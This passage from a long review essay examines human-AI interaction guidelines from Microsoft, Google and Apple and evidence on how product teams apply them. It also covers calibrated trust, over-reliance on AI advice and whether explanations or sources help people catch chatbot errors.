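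The overall figure makes the rules look better supported than they are. Some of the comparisons had almost inevitable results. For rule 7, 97% of people preferred a product with a button for calling up design suggestions to one without it. Asking people to choose between two products can also hide how little they cared. For rule 1, 86% chose the product with the detailed description, but none of their ratings showed a statistically significant difference between the two products. The result for rule 9 is much stronger, because whether people could edit the AI's suggestion accounted for about a third of the variation in how much they felt in control.

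The people who preferred the rule-breaking product often had good reasons. For rule 4, Li and colleagues described software that explained acronyms. One version showed only the meanings relevant to the user's workplace and document, while the other always used a standard list, which 26 of 66 people preferred. Some wanted to see every possible meaning, some expected the software to choose wrongly, and a few did not want it looking through their work. For rule 5, one product suggested corrections politely and the other announced, "You made a mistake." Of the 18 people who preferred the blunt version, 13 liked its tone, and one explained that the product sounded more confident and so deserved more trust than their own judgement. A confident tone is a poor reason to trust software, and designers should expect some users to reason this way.

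One of the failed surveys tested rule 2, on showing how well the system works. It compared a product that offered "designs you might like" with one that offered "designs you will like". The researchers meant "might" as an admission that the product could be wrong. One participant asked whether they were trolling. Of the 60 people surveyed, 22 could not tell the two products apart, and another 20 noticed the different word but did not take it as a sign of quality.

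Yet the 2019 paper uses almost the same device as its model example of rule 2. A participant found a music service that used the phrase "we think you'll like" and rated it as a clear application of the rule. The participant, a professional, saw an honest warning in wording that most ordinary readers passed over. Because they passed over it, the surveys also produced no result for the rule that most directly concerns calibrated trust.

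Another reason not to treat preference as proof of benefit is that following a rule generally pleased people about as much when the product worked well only sometimes as when it worked well most of the time. *Measuring User Experience Inclusivity in Human-AI Interaction via Five User Problem-Solving Styles* (2021), which uses the same 1,043 participants, reports a substantial difference only for rule 13, on learning from the user. For rule 11, the explanation raised trust very slightly more in the worse product. Li and colleagues find it concerning that an explanation can raise trust merely by being there. Wanting an explanation is reasonable, but a survey of imaginary products cannot show whether people would use it to catch a mistake.

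### Google's guidebook and the other lists

Google organised its guidebook around the work of building a product, whereas Microsoft's list follows the user's experience of one. The first of the guidebook's six chapters, on user needs and defining success, opens with the warning that "even the best AI will fail" if it offers users nothing unique. The second covers finding and evaluating data. The third covers mental models, or what users believe about how the system works, and how to prepare users for changes in it. The remaining chapters cover explanation and trust, feedback and control, and errors. The guidebook also includes design patterns, case studies, a glossary and a workshop kit. Many of its examples come from three made-up apps, for running, identifying plants and learning.

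On the page that introduces the chapters, Google (2019) describes the later revisions only as "new insights". This lack of detail is normal for a company handbook, but it makes the guidebook harder to evaluate, because a study of one edition may not apply to the next.

*A Comparative Analysis of Industry Human-AI Interaction Guidelines* (Wright, Wang and colleagues, 2020) is the most careful comparison of the company lists. It counts 18 guidelines from Microsoft, 113 from Google and 59 from Apple, and sorts their statements into twelve categories. The three lists add up to 190, yet the paper reports sorting 194 statements after leaving some out. The lists differ enough in emphasis that this discrepancy hardly matters.

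Nearly 40% of Microsoft's list concerns users' expectations and mental models. Google gives far more space than the others to training data and model training, which Microsoft had filtered out and Apple almost ignored. Apple concentrates on a smooth experience. Only Apple gives advice on calibration, meaning the initial setup of a feature for a particular person, and it tells developers not to ask anyone to do it more than once. Wright and colleagues suggest that the lists reflect how the companies wrote them. Microsoft worked like an academic team and was the only one to publish its method. Google drew on its product teams and on research, while Apple gave no references or data and seems to have relied on its own design principles.

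All three companies gave advice about errors, with 26 statements between them, but they made only seven about fairness, some as empty as "commit to fairness". Only five of the nearly 200 statements addressed whether AI would add value to the product at all. In 2020 the companies' advice was overwhelmingly about what to do after someone had decided to use AI, even though human-centred AI is supposed to begin with a human need.

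IBM also has a list, which Wright and colleagues mention but do not analyse. Li and colleagues cite it as an example of guidance that teaches designers the basics of AI and machine learning. They also mention general guidance from SAP and advice from Amazon and Facebook on conversational systems.

### In product teams

It is harder to find out what happens when a team tries to follow such advice, and the best evidence comes from a study that Google paid for. Yildirim and colleagues interviewed 31 people from 23 product teams in 14 organisations about how they used the Google guidebook. Sixteen worked at Google. All 31 already used the guidebook, nearly all were designers, user researchers or product managers, and none were engineers or data scientists. Two of the researchers had helped to develop similar industry guidelines, though they did not conduct the interviews, and Google's legal department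 took part in reviewing the paper. The study probably makes the guidebook look more popular than it is, so the difficulties it reports deserve more weight than its praise.

People often used the guidebook to teach themselves and their colleagues, or to win arguments, though the researchers had expected to hear mainly about design decisions. One designer gave a talk based on it to 60 to 80 colleagues. A product manager said that without agreed principles, a discussion about a feature comes down to "everyone's personal preference or opinion". User researchers cited the guidebook when data scientists doubted that their interview findings applied more widely. Eleven of the 23 teams had also written their own guidelines, often using Google's as a benchmark, because they wanted examples from their own field. A designer of medical software, for instance, wanted examples from medical imaging.

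People referred most often to the chapter on explanation and trust, and hardly used the chapter on data. Most worked with models that someone else had trained, and only three of the 20 interviewees who were not managers had helped to collect the original training data. So the data chapter, which most distinguishes the guidebook from Microsoft's and Apple's lists, was of little use to the designers who read it. The study did not include the engineers and data scientists who could have used it.

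Interviewees also described several cases in which teams dropped or postponed advice. A user researcher who wanted to add explanations to a product was asked, "what priority is this?" Her colleagues wondered whether explanations belonged in the first release. The design team got its way by mocking up a few versions and testing them with users. Another team launched image classification features without good ways for users to give feedback, and was still adding controls after seeing how the features affected people. A third interviewee said most of the lessons came during internal testing of the live feature, when any change was slow and expensive.

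Advice about whether to use AI was the hardest to follow. One designer did not believe that everything needed machine learning, but rarely had the chance to ask whether a project did, because projects arrived "pre-baked with machine learning". A product manager described a data science team assigned to predict when a search had loaded all its results, so that the search could stop. When the team finally did some user research, it found that people cared only about the first three results. Several others recalled projects that failed or were cancelled, and wished they had spent longer defining the problem.

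In these accounts, people set the advice aside because the release schedule took priority or because someone more senior had made the decision before the advice reached them, not because they thought it was wrong. Better wording would not fix either problem. The guidebook has a chapter on user needs, and some teams found its worksheets useful. In one medical project, colleagues separately wrote down who the product was for and what it would do for them, and discovered that they disagreed. But interviewees complained that the guidebook mostly helps improve existing designs. Some had made their own charts of AI's capabilities to help them look for problems worth solving.

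Most interviewees believed the guidance had improved their products, and some mentioned higher adoption or satisfaction. Several also said the effect was hard to measure. One wanted to know how other teams decided that a product was "good enough" to launch. Since even committed users of the guidebook struggled to tell what difference it made, their favourable impression is weak evidence that it works.

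### What practitioners say they value

In *What is Human-Centeredness in Human-Centered AI?*, Pyae (2025) surveyed people beyond the guidebook's users. He first collected 81 definitions of human-centred AI, extracted 78 attributes from them and reduced these to 26 with the help of 15 experts. He then asked 120 people, from newcomers to experts in AI, to rate the importance of each attribute from 1 to 7.

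"Human values" had the highest average score, at 5.91. "Human control" scored 5.38, and people disagreed about it more. "User involvement in the design process" scored 5.33, which is striking because testing with users makes human-centred design a method and not just an attitude. The order is only a rough guide, though, because the gap between human values and user involvement is about half a point and several of the attributes are hard to tell apart. The list includes both "human needs" and "user needs", and both "usability" and "user-friendliness".

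People rated all of these attributes as fairly important, which is easy to do in a survey. Pyae did not ask them to choose between involving users and meeting a launch date, as the teams in Yildirim and colleagues' study had to do.

### When the product is an agent

The Microsoft team developed its guidelines using products with graphical interfaces, where the AI mostly sorted, suggested or completed something. AI agents do more on their own. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2025) compared what companies promise agents will do with what happens when people try them. It reviewed the marketing of 102 products and grouped the promises into three kinds: operating other software for the user, creating documents such as slides or websites, and finding and analysing information.

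They then watched 31 people use two agents, OpenAI's Operator and Manus. Each person attempted two of three tasks, with 20 minutes for each: planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a ten-minute talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development. The researchers chose tasks they knew the agents could do, and most people managed them reasonably well. They did best at the holiday task and worst at the budget task. Participants were generally impressed, even when they failed to finish.

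Even so, Shome and colleagues identified five recurring problems. The agents' abilities did not match what people expected. They were designed as if users already trusted them, before giving any grounds for trust, and did not allow for different ways of working together. The agents also produced too much text for people to follow and were bad at judging their own abilities and limits.

Microsoft's rules 1, 2 and 10, which were six years old by then, address at least three of these problems. This is some evidence that the rules identify real difficulties, but publishing them did not prevent those difficulties. Two thirds of the study's participants used generative AI daily or almost daily, so beginners might have struggled more. The study is also a limited guide to the present, because agents have improved and OpenAI had already merged Operator into ChatGPT by the time the paper came out.

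Both agents had a "Take Over" button that let the user control the agent's computer directly. Someone planning a holiday could press it at any time, but would first have to notice that the agent was about to go wrong. Microsoft's team had drafted a rule on this, "informing the user when to take control", but merged it into rule 10 after finding few examples in the products it inspected.

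## Trust: matching reliance to how often the system is right

The "Take Over" button on an AI agent only helps someone who can tell when to press it. Human-centred AI's solution is calibrated trust, which researchers have mostly studied with simpler systems that recommend an answer and leave the decision to a person. They distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, which is what the person does with the answer. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) review 22 such studies and point out that either can occur without the other. People sometimes have to rely on a system they distrust, and they may trust one mainly because it agrees with them. Researchers can measure trust with a questionnaire, but to measure reliance they need cases with known answers and a record of what people did.

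### Counting the mistakes

Suppose an AI helps an office assistant sort a manager's email. For each of 100 messages, the AI gives a yes or no answer on whether the manager needs to see it, and the assistant makes the final decision. The AI is right on 80 messages and wrong on 20. The assistant follows 72 of the AI's right answers and 15 of its wrong ones.

Over-reliance is the share of wrong answers that the person follows, here 15 of 20, or 75%. Under-reliance is the share of right answers that the person rejects, here 8 of 80, or 10%. The assistant therefore follows 72 right answers and rejects 5 wrong ones. Since the only options are yes and no, rejecting a wrong answer always gives the right one, so the assistant gets 72 + 5 = 77 messages right, compared with 80 for the AI alone. If the assistant followed only 8 of the wrong answers, over-reliance would fall to 40% and the score would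 rise to 72 + 12 = 84.

Complementary performance means that a person and an AI together score higher than either does alone, so whether 84 qualifies also depends on what the assistant scores alone. If that score is 70, then 84 qualifies, because it beats both the assistant and the AI. An assistant who scores 90 alone would do better to work without the AI.

| What the assistant does | Right answers followed (of 80) | Wrong answers followed (of 20) | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Score |
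|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses most of the AI's errors | 72 | 15 | 75% | 10% | 77 |
| Catches most of the AI's errors | 72 | 8 | 40% | 10% | 84 |
| Follows every answer | 80 | 20 | 100% | 0% | 80 |
| Follows 80 answers at random | 64 | 16 | 80% | 20% | 68 |

An assistant who follows every answer has the highest possible over-reliance but still scores 80, three more than the assistant who misses most of the errors. Reducing over-reliance is therefore not worthwhile if it lowers the overall score. Following 80 answers chosen at random scores even lower, although the share of answers followed exactly matches the AI's average accuracy. The assistant who scores 84 also follows 80 answers, but mostly the right ones. For this reason, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates how often people follow an AI from how well they can tell when its advice is good.

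If *a* is the AI's accuracy, *u* the rate of under-reliance and *o* the rate of over-reliance, the person and the AI together have an accuracy of *a*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *o*). This is higher than *a* only when (1 − *a*)(1 − *o*) is greater than *au*, which means the person has to reject more wrong answers than right ones. With more than two options the condition is stricter, because someone can reject a wrong answer and then choose another wrong one.

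A weakness of these rates is that they count every agreement as reliance. If the assistant would have hidden an urgent invoice anyway, the AI's bad advice changed nothing. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore counts over-reliance only when someone starts with the right answer, sees wrong advice and switches. Ten of the studies in Raees and Papangelis's review take this stricter approach and ten use the simpler rates, so figures from different papers are often not comparable. The stricter approach also requires people to answer before they see the advice. People using an email filter don't do this, and answering first may itself make people think harder.

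### How to show confidence

The assistant could catch more errors if the AI marked its doubtful answers. The *Explainability + Trust* chapter of Google's guidebook describes four ways of showing a model's confidence.

Categories such as high, medium and low are easy to read, but the team has to choose the cut-offs and tell users what to do in each case. Ranked alternatives list the model's best few guesses, so a plant app might list poison oak, then maple, then blackberry. They are most useful when the model is unsure, because seeing several options prompts people to use their own judgement. Google considers percentages risky because beginners may not know whether 80% is high or low for the task. A hiker deciding whether to touch a leaf, for example, should want much more than 80%. Charts, such as a financial forecast with a shaded range, often work best for experts.

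Google also advises designers not to show the system's confidence when it would not affect what the user does, as with the difference between 85.8% and 87%. Designers should consider hiding a figure that could mislead, because an overly high score may cause people to accept a bad result blindly. The chapter recommends finding out whether showing confidence helps before deciding how to show it.

*Building Trusted AI Products with the PAIR Guidebook*, a Google training exercise, applies this advice to an imaginary film app. The designer decides against showing a percentage and instead displays a row of films with the likeliest match first. This is sensible for choosing a film, where a mistake does little harm. But viewers can't tell from a ranked list whether the top film is a strong match or merely the best of a poor selection, so the list does little to calibrate their trust.

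The chapter is less consistent about what such displays are for. It recommends calibrated trust and has teams place interactions on a scale from "No trust" to "Too much trust". Yet it opens by calling explanations critical for "building trust", and it later suggests research to test whether showing confidence "increases trust and makes it easier for people to make decisions", as if these went together. One of its four sample questions for users is "What, if anything, would increase your trust in this recommendation?" The others ask how much people trust the recommendation, what questions they have about it and how satisfied they are with the explanation.

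A team could ask all four questions and never learn whether anyone had followed a wrong recommendation. Google reconciles the two aims by distinguishing short-term from long-term trust. Admitting that a prediction could be wrong may reduce trust in that prediction, but people may rely on the product more in the long term because it disappoints them less. This is plausible when users eventually discover the mistakes, but with an email filter they may never do so. A better test would include some recommendations that the team knows are wrong and count how many people accept them.

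### What people and AI achieve together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments of that kind, published between January 2020 and June 2023. They started with 5,126 papers and kept 74 that reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. They expressed each of the 370 resulting differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary, so that they could compare tasks as different as diagnosing patients and spotting fake reviews.

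People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations on average, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 (confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). On the researchers' measures alone, it would usually have been better to use only the better one. Matching the better one is a demanding benchmark, because a team choosing a design may not know beforehand which that will be.

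The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. One experiment in the analysis shows both patterns, with the same screen layout and an AI that was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People identified 55% of fake hotel reviews correctly by themselves and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to copy it. On photographs of birds, they scored 81% by themselves and 90% with the AI.

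Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. This fits the bird and hotel results, and it would mean that the participants in those two experiments differed in that judgement, which the worked example depends on. It is still a hypothesis, because the analysis compared experiments that differed in many other ways.

The type of task mattered too. Combinations lost 0.27 on tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options. They gained 0.19 on tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, but this gain rests on only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance. In over 95% of the systems studied, the AI gave its input and a person then made the final decision. The guidebook's advice on confidence mostly assumes the same arrangement.

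Showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average, which counts against designers' hope that it will calibrate trust. A few displays may still work, since the result is an average over many. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) notes that some ways of expressing a chatbot's uncertainty have helped in experiments while others have not. A display is also only as reliable as the confidence figure it shows, and *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) warns that models' stated uncertainty often matches their real accuracy poorly.

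Most of the 2024 evidence concerned older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, published a new analysis limited to generative AI. They used AI agents to find and read the papers and extract the numbers, and they plan to repeat the process as new studies appear. Across 1,955 comparisons in 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. Only 171 comparisons also measured the AI by itself. In these, people with AI did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35, or by 0.20 with unusual experiments left out.

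The agents may have missed or misread papers, and people checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage. Even so, two almost entirely separate sets of experiments show the same pattern, which is fairly strong evidence that it is real. The pattern is also disappointing, because in 2024 the same researchers had named creative work with generative AI as a promising place to look for complementary performance, and better AI has not produced it on average.

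### Making people think first

If people follow bad advice because they barely examine it, a designer could make them stop and think. In the best-known test of this idea, *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time.

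In the ordinary designs, people immediately saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation. One version also showed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The other designs made people answer before they saw the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it. Buçinca and colleagues call these cognitive forcing functions. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and pauses to interrupt hasty diagnoses.

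When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people using the ordinary designs followed it 64% of the time. The obstacles reduced this to 48%, and the share of people who found the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27%. That was still far below the 49% who found it on the same questions without AI. The note about confidence made no significant difference.

Over all the questions, however, the obstacles did not improve accuracy. People found the right ingredient 57% of the time with them and 56% without, compared with 42% for people who had no AI. Since the AI was wrong on only a quarter of the questions, these averages imply that the obstacles lowered accuracy from roughly 72% to 67% when the AI was right, because people rejected more of its good advice. This offset most of what they gained by rejecting bad advice.

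A later experiment, *Beyond Recommender* (2024), found the same trade-off with a different remedy. Compared with an AI that recommended an answer, one that played devil's advocate reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance, whether the AI performed well or badly. An AI that offered analysis without a recommendation reduced both, but only when it performed badly.

Buçinca and colleagues also found that the more people liked and trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. A team that asks users what would increase their trust may therefore be led towards the designs that leave people least able to catch a mistake. The obstacles also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who do not, so adding them may widen the gap between users. The study is old, its AI was simulated and participants had little at stake, but it remains one of the clearest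 demonstrations that reducing over-reliance and making better decisions are different goals.

### Reliance on chatbots

A chatbot answers almost any question fluently, even when it is wrong. In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested what people do with such answers. In their first experiment, 359 people each tried seven puzzles in which the answer that comes to mind first is wrong. Two thirds of them could consult ChatGPT, which the researchers had secretly set up to give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others.

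Shaw and Nave found that people with a chatbot consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones, which is close to the assistant who misses most of the AI's errors. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. It was wrong about half the time, so they averaged about 51%, slightly better than people without it. But people's confidence in their answers rose much more, from 65% to 77%.

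In a later experiment, the researchers paid people for accuracy and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. According to Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), this made people far more likely to overrule the chatbot's mistakes. The result is encouraging, but people often don't get immediate feedback outside an experiment. Someone who asks a chatbot about a tax rule may wait a year to find out that the answer was wrong.

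People can also respond to doubt by not answering. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people, who could decline to answer any question. The researchers asked about small details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, because the AI model got nearly all of these wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI said "I don't know" 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those who could ask the AI.

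In another of the experiments, access to the AI cut correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from about 30 to 76. Paying ten cents for a right answer and deducting ten for a wrong one raised accuracy with the AI to 17%. When the AI's answer appeared on the screen without anyone asking for it, as AI summaries do in search engines, "I don't know" responses fell from 35% to 1%.

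These experiments are good evidence that people fail to notice when a question is too hard for a chatbot, but weaker evidence that they rely on chatbots too much in general. Marcoccia and colleagues accept that following AI advice is usually rational, so they chose questions the chatbot would get wrong. When they tried three newer models, all failed on the hardest question but often got the others right. A person who has found chatbots reliable for months has no obvious reason to expect a wrong answer about a football shirt.

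Kim and colleagues gave 308 people difficult factual questions and prepared answers from a made-up chatbot. Clickable sources made people rely less on wrong answers and more on right ones, whereas explanations increased reliance on both. Unlike a general warning, sources let people check the particular answer they are reading. But the sources have to be accurate and relevant, and chatbots sometimes cite pages that do not support what they say.

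Another approach is to intervene only when someone seems to be relying on a chatbot carelessly. Liu and colleagues planted false information in a chatbot's answers, then recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people who used it for a quiz, a summary and a travel plan. People who accepted the errors tended to skip the instructions and paste whole passages. Some asked follow-up questions because they had doubts, but still accepted the false answer. People who caught the errors read the task first and edited what they pasted.

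A product could use such signs to decide when to suggest a check, without interrupting everyone. But the study found only a correlation between the habits and over-reliance, and its design encouraged reliance. The researchers set the time limits so that people would need the chatbot, and warned them that they might earn less if they did not use it.

Some failures that look like misplaced trust begin earlier, with what people tell the chatbot. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 people in the UK to work out what might be wrong in medical scenarios and whether to seek care. Given the full written scenarios, the chatbots named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, worse than a control group who mostly used internet searches or their own knowledge.

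Many people left out important symptoms, so the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only about two thirds to three quarters of the conversations. When a chatbot did mention one, people often left it out of their final answer. Better calibrated trust might have helped with the final answer, but it could not have supplied the missing symptoms. The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which are now well out of date, and newer ones may ask better questions.

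Trained users can get much more from a chatbot. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial in which 68 medical students diagnosed cases with or without a chatbot. Those with one ranked the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. Medical students probably know better than most patients which details matter, but the two studies differ in too many ways to prove that this explains their different results.

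### When the AI is usually right

As an AI improves, the same habits of checking it can start to lower the score. The assistant who catches most of the AI's errors raised the score from 80 to 84 by rejecting 10% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. If a new version of the AI is right about 95 of every 100 messages and the assistant rejects answers at the same rates, the pair will score between 88 and 89. The manager's mail will be better sorted than before, but the assistant will be making the AI's work worse, because the AI alone would score 95.

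There are only five errors left to catch, and an assistant who rejects 10% of the 95 right answers throws away nine or ten. Even catching all five errors would not make up for that. An assistant who catches three of the five comes out ahead only if they reject no more than two right answers. Warning people to be sceptical therefore becomes less useful, and can do harm, as the AI gets better than they are. Shaw and Nave themselves write that deferring to a statistically better system can be "adaptive or even optimal".

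Accuracy is not always the right measure, however. When misses do far more harm than false alarms, it may be sensible to check everything the AI would hide, even if most of the checks find nothing. The person may also have information that the AI lacks, for example that the manager is about to move house. Google usefully suggests telling users what data the system draws on, so that they can recognise when they have critical information that is missing from it. In some settings the law or ordinary ethics requires a person to decide. The practical question is then whether the AI improves that person's decisions, and on average it does.

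Where none of these reasons applies, dividing the work makes more sense than having a person review every answer. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task, but the comparison was exploratory and the result may reflect other differences between the experiments. Their 2024 analysis included only three experiments that divided the work in advance.

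For the manager's email, the AI could sort the 85 messages it is surest about and pass the other 15 to the assistant. If four of its five errors are among those 15, the AI would have got 11 of them right, so an assistant who gets 12 right brings the total to 96. That gain of one message depends on the errors being concentrated where the AI's confidence is low. If they are spread evenly, the assistant has to get all 15 right to do better than the AI.

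## Explanations: what users are told and whether it helps

People who review an AI's answers need a way to spot the wrong ones, and designers often hope that explanations will provide it. In the surveys about imaginary office products, 98% preferred the product that gave a reason for what it did, but this doesn't show that people can use such reasons to catch mistakes.

### The plant app

In its chapter on explanation and trust, Google uses a made-up plant app to illustrate the types of explanation. The broadest type describes how the whole app works, such as by using colour, leaf shape and other factors. Other types explain a single result. The app might report that a photo probably shows poison oak because of certain features, or that a leaf is not a maple because it doesn't have five points. Google calls the maple example a counterfactual because it explains why the AI did not reach some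 other answer.

The app can also explain which data it used. It might tell a user that it made them a field guide to trees because they submit many pictures of maples and oaks. Or it might tell everyone that three quarters of the plants in its training data are native to North America and one quarter to South America, so that a hiker in Peru knows to be more careful. When the reason for an answer is hard to put into words, the app can show similar pictures of poison oak and of other leaves for the user to compare. It can also let people experiment. A user who suspects that the app gave too much weight to a leaf's colour can change the lighting, take another photo and see whether the answer changes.

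Google presents all these as ways to help people understand the app, but some are more useful than others for judging a particular answer. The general description is the same whether the app is right or wrong about the plant in front of the hiker. The comparison pictures and the second photo give the hiker some way to check the answer.

According to Google, "the best explanation is likely a partial one", which leaves out whatever is unknown, too complex or not useful. This is sensible, because even developers may not know exactly how a complex model produced a result. Google recommends no explanation at all in some cases, such as when a phone camera adjusts to the light, and more detail when a mistake would have serious consequences. A navigation app need not explain its arrival time for a daily commute, but it should tell someone driving to the airport that its traffic data refreshes only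 once an hour.

Google also advises teams to avoid explanations that would reveal private data or "proprietary techniques" (methods a company wants to keep to itself). Before they give up on an explanation for this reason, it advises them to consider a partial one and weigh the effect on users' trust. Secrecy about techniques mainly protects the company, unlike secrecy about private data, which protects people.

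The chapter makes an exception for software that a government uses to sentence criminals. Google would expect disclosure in that case to be complete enough for an outsider to replicate the results, because the decision must be fair and open to challenge. The exception is right, but it is hard to reconcile with the advice about proprietary techniques when a private company sells the software to the court. It also raises the question of why someone refused a job or a loan should accept less. Full disclosure also serves a different purpose from the chapter's other explanations. An expert working for the defence could use it to look for errors, but most defendants would still need a partial explanation to understand what happened to them.

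### Understanding, catching errors and feeling confident

Google says that "explainability and trust are inherently linked", and that teams should consider how each explanation might decrease, maintain or increase trust. Linking the two makes it easy to confuse three aims of an explanation: helping people understand a system well enough to predict what it will do, helping them notice when an answer is wrong, and making them feel more confident in the system. A team working on the plant app could measure these separately by asking hikers to predict how the app will label a new photo, counting how many catch a wrong label, and asking how confident they feel.

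One of Google's own examples shows that maintaining users' trust can differ from informing them accurately. Someone who rarely eats Italian food opens a restaurant app in Little Italy in New York and sees only Italian restaurants. The app explains that it recommends only places within one block. Google expects this explanation to maintain the user's trust, and here it should, because the explanation is true and the user now knows to widen the search. But an equally plausible false explanation would have maintained trust just as well.

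Hattab (2026), in *Human Agency, Causality, and the Human Computer Interface in High-Stakes Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers too often stop at asking whether an explanation is readable or satisfying. He considers an explanation useful only if it helps someone take the right action, such as correcting or overriding the system. He is especially critical of popular methods that list which features of the data counted most towards a result. A doctor might learn from such a list that fever weighed heavily in a diagnosis, but not whether the fever caused the condition or whether both had another cause. When people ask why, he writes, they usually want to know why this happened instead of something else, or what they would have to change to get a different result.

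Hattab offers an argument and a proposed design, but no experiment showing that causal explanations would work better. He also criticises lists of features too harshly in some cases. If the plant app reports that it relied on five-pointed leaves and the hiker can see that the leaf has three points, the hiker has learned something useful without a causal explanation.

### Two experiments from 2021

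Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), tested whether people do better with a simple model whose workings they can see. In a series of experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model used either two facts about each apartment or eight. Some participants could see how it calculated the price, including how much it added for each bathroom, while others saw only the result.

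People who could see the workings of the two-fact model understood it better, as shown by their better predictions of its estimates, but the researchers did not find that they followed those estimates more closely. People who could see a model's workings were also worse at noticing and correcting the large mistakes it made on unusual apartments. The researchers suspected that the extra information overloaded them.

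In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations help people and AI do better together. Participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as the people, so they had a good chance of correcting each other. People working with the AI did better than either alone, but explanations did not increase the improvement. They made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Kim and colleagues cite this as one of several studies in which explanations increased reliance on wrong answers.

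Both experiments used AI that is primitive by today's standards. This matters less than it would in a test of what AI can do, because the main findings are about how people read explanations. But explanations have changed a lot since then. A chatbot gives a paragraph of fluent prose instead of a table of weights or highlighted words.

### Why a good explanation can support a wrong answer

Kim and colleagues prepared explanations for a made-up chatbot, Theta, by asking ChatGPT why the right answer to each question was correct, and then why the wrong answer was correct. ChatGPT produced similar paragraphs for both. When Theta gave an explanation without sources, participants rated its justification 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones.

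These two figures largely explain why a persuasive explanation can increase agreement with wrong answers. An explanation helps readers tell right answers from wrong ones only if it tends to look worse when the answer is wrong. These explanations looked equally good in both cases, so they made both kinds of answer more convincing. Agreement rose from 67% to 78% for right answers and from 78% to 83% for wrong ones. Agreement with wrong answers was high from the start because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong. Explanations also made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. About two thirds or more said they were likely to ask one when they saw neither an explanation nor sources. With an explanation, this fell to 28%, even when the answer was wrong.

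Links to sources worked better, reducing agreement with wrong answers from 78% to 68%. But when Theta gave both sources and an explanation, 77% of people agreed with its wrong answers, almost as many as when it gave neither. Whether chatbots should show sources and leave out the explanation depends on how often they are right.

The first two columns of figures below come from the experiment, in which Theta was right half the time. The other two combine those figures into an overall score, first for a chatbot as accurate as Theta and then for one that is right 90% of the time, assuming people would respond to it in the same way.

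| What the chatbot shows | People correct when it is right | People correct when it is wrong | Overall, if it is right 50% of the time | Overall, if it is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| All three | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

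People do best with sources alone when using the unreliable chatbot, but with both sources and an explanation when using the reliable one, because the explanation then persuades them to accept many more right answers than wrong ones. On these figures, adding an explanation to the sources starts to help once the chatbot is right about 57% of the time. Kim and colleagues make the same point in general terms. However, the calculation assumes that people would respond in the same way however accurate the chatbot was, and someone who knows that a chatbot is usually right may check it less. It also gives every mistake the same weight, which would be unwise for questions about poisonous plants.

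### When an explanation makes an answer cheap to check

Some of Theta's explanations helped people catch its mistakes. When asked whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, Theta wrongly answered yes. Its explanation gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. Brazil's share is therefore roughly half, so readers could catch the error with simple arithmetic even if they knew nothing about South America.

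Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves like this. People agreed with these answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% for wrong answers whose explanations were consistent. Some of the difference may be due to the particular questions, since there were only three. Even 70% is discouraging, because the explanations themselves showed that the answers were wrong.

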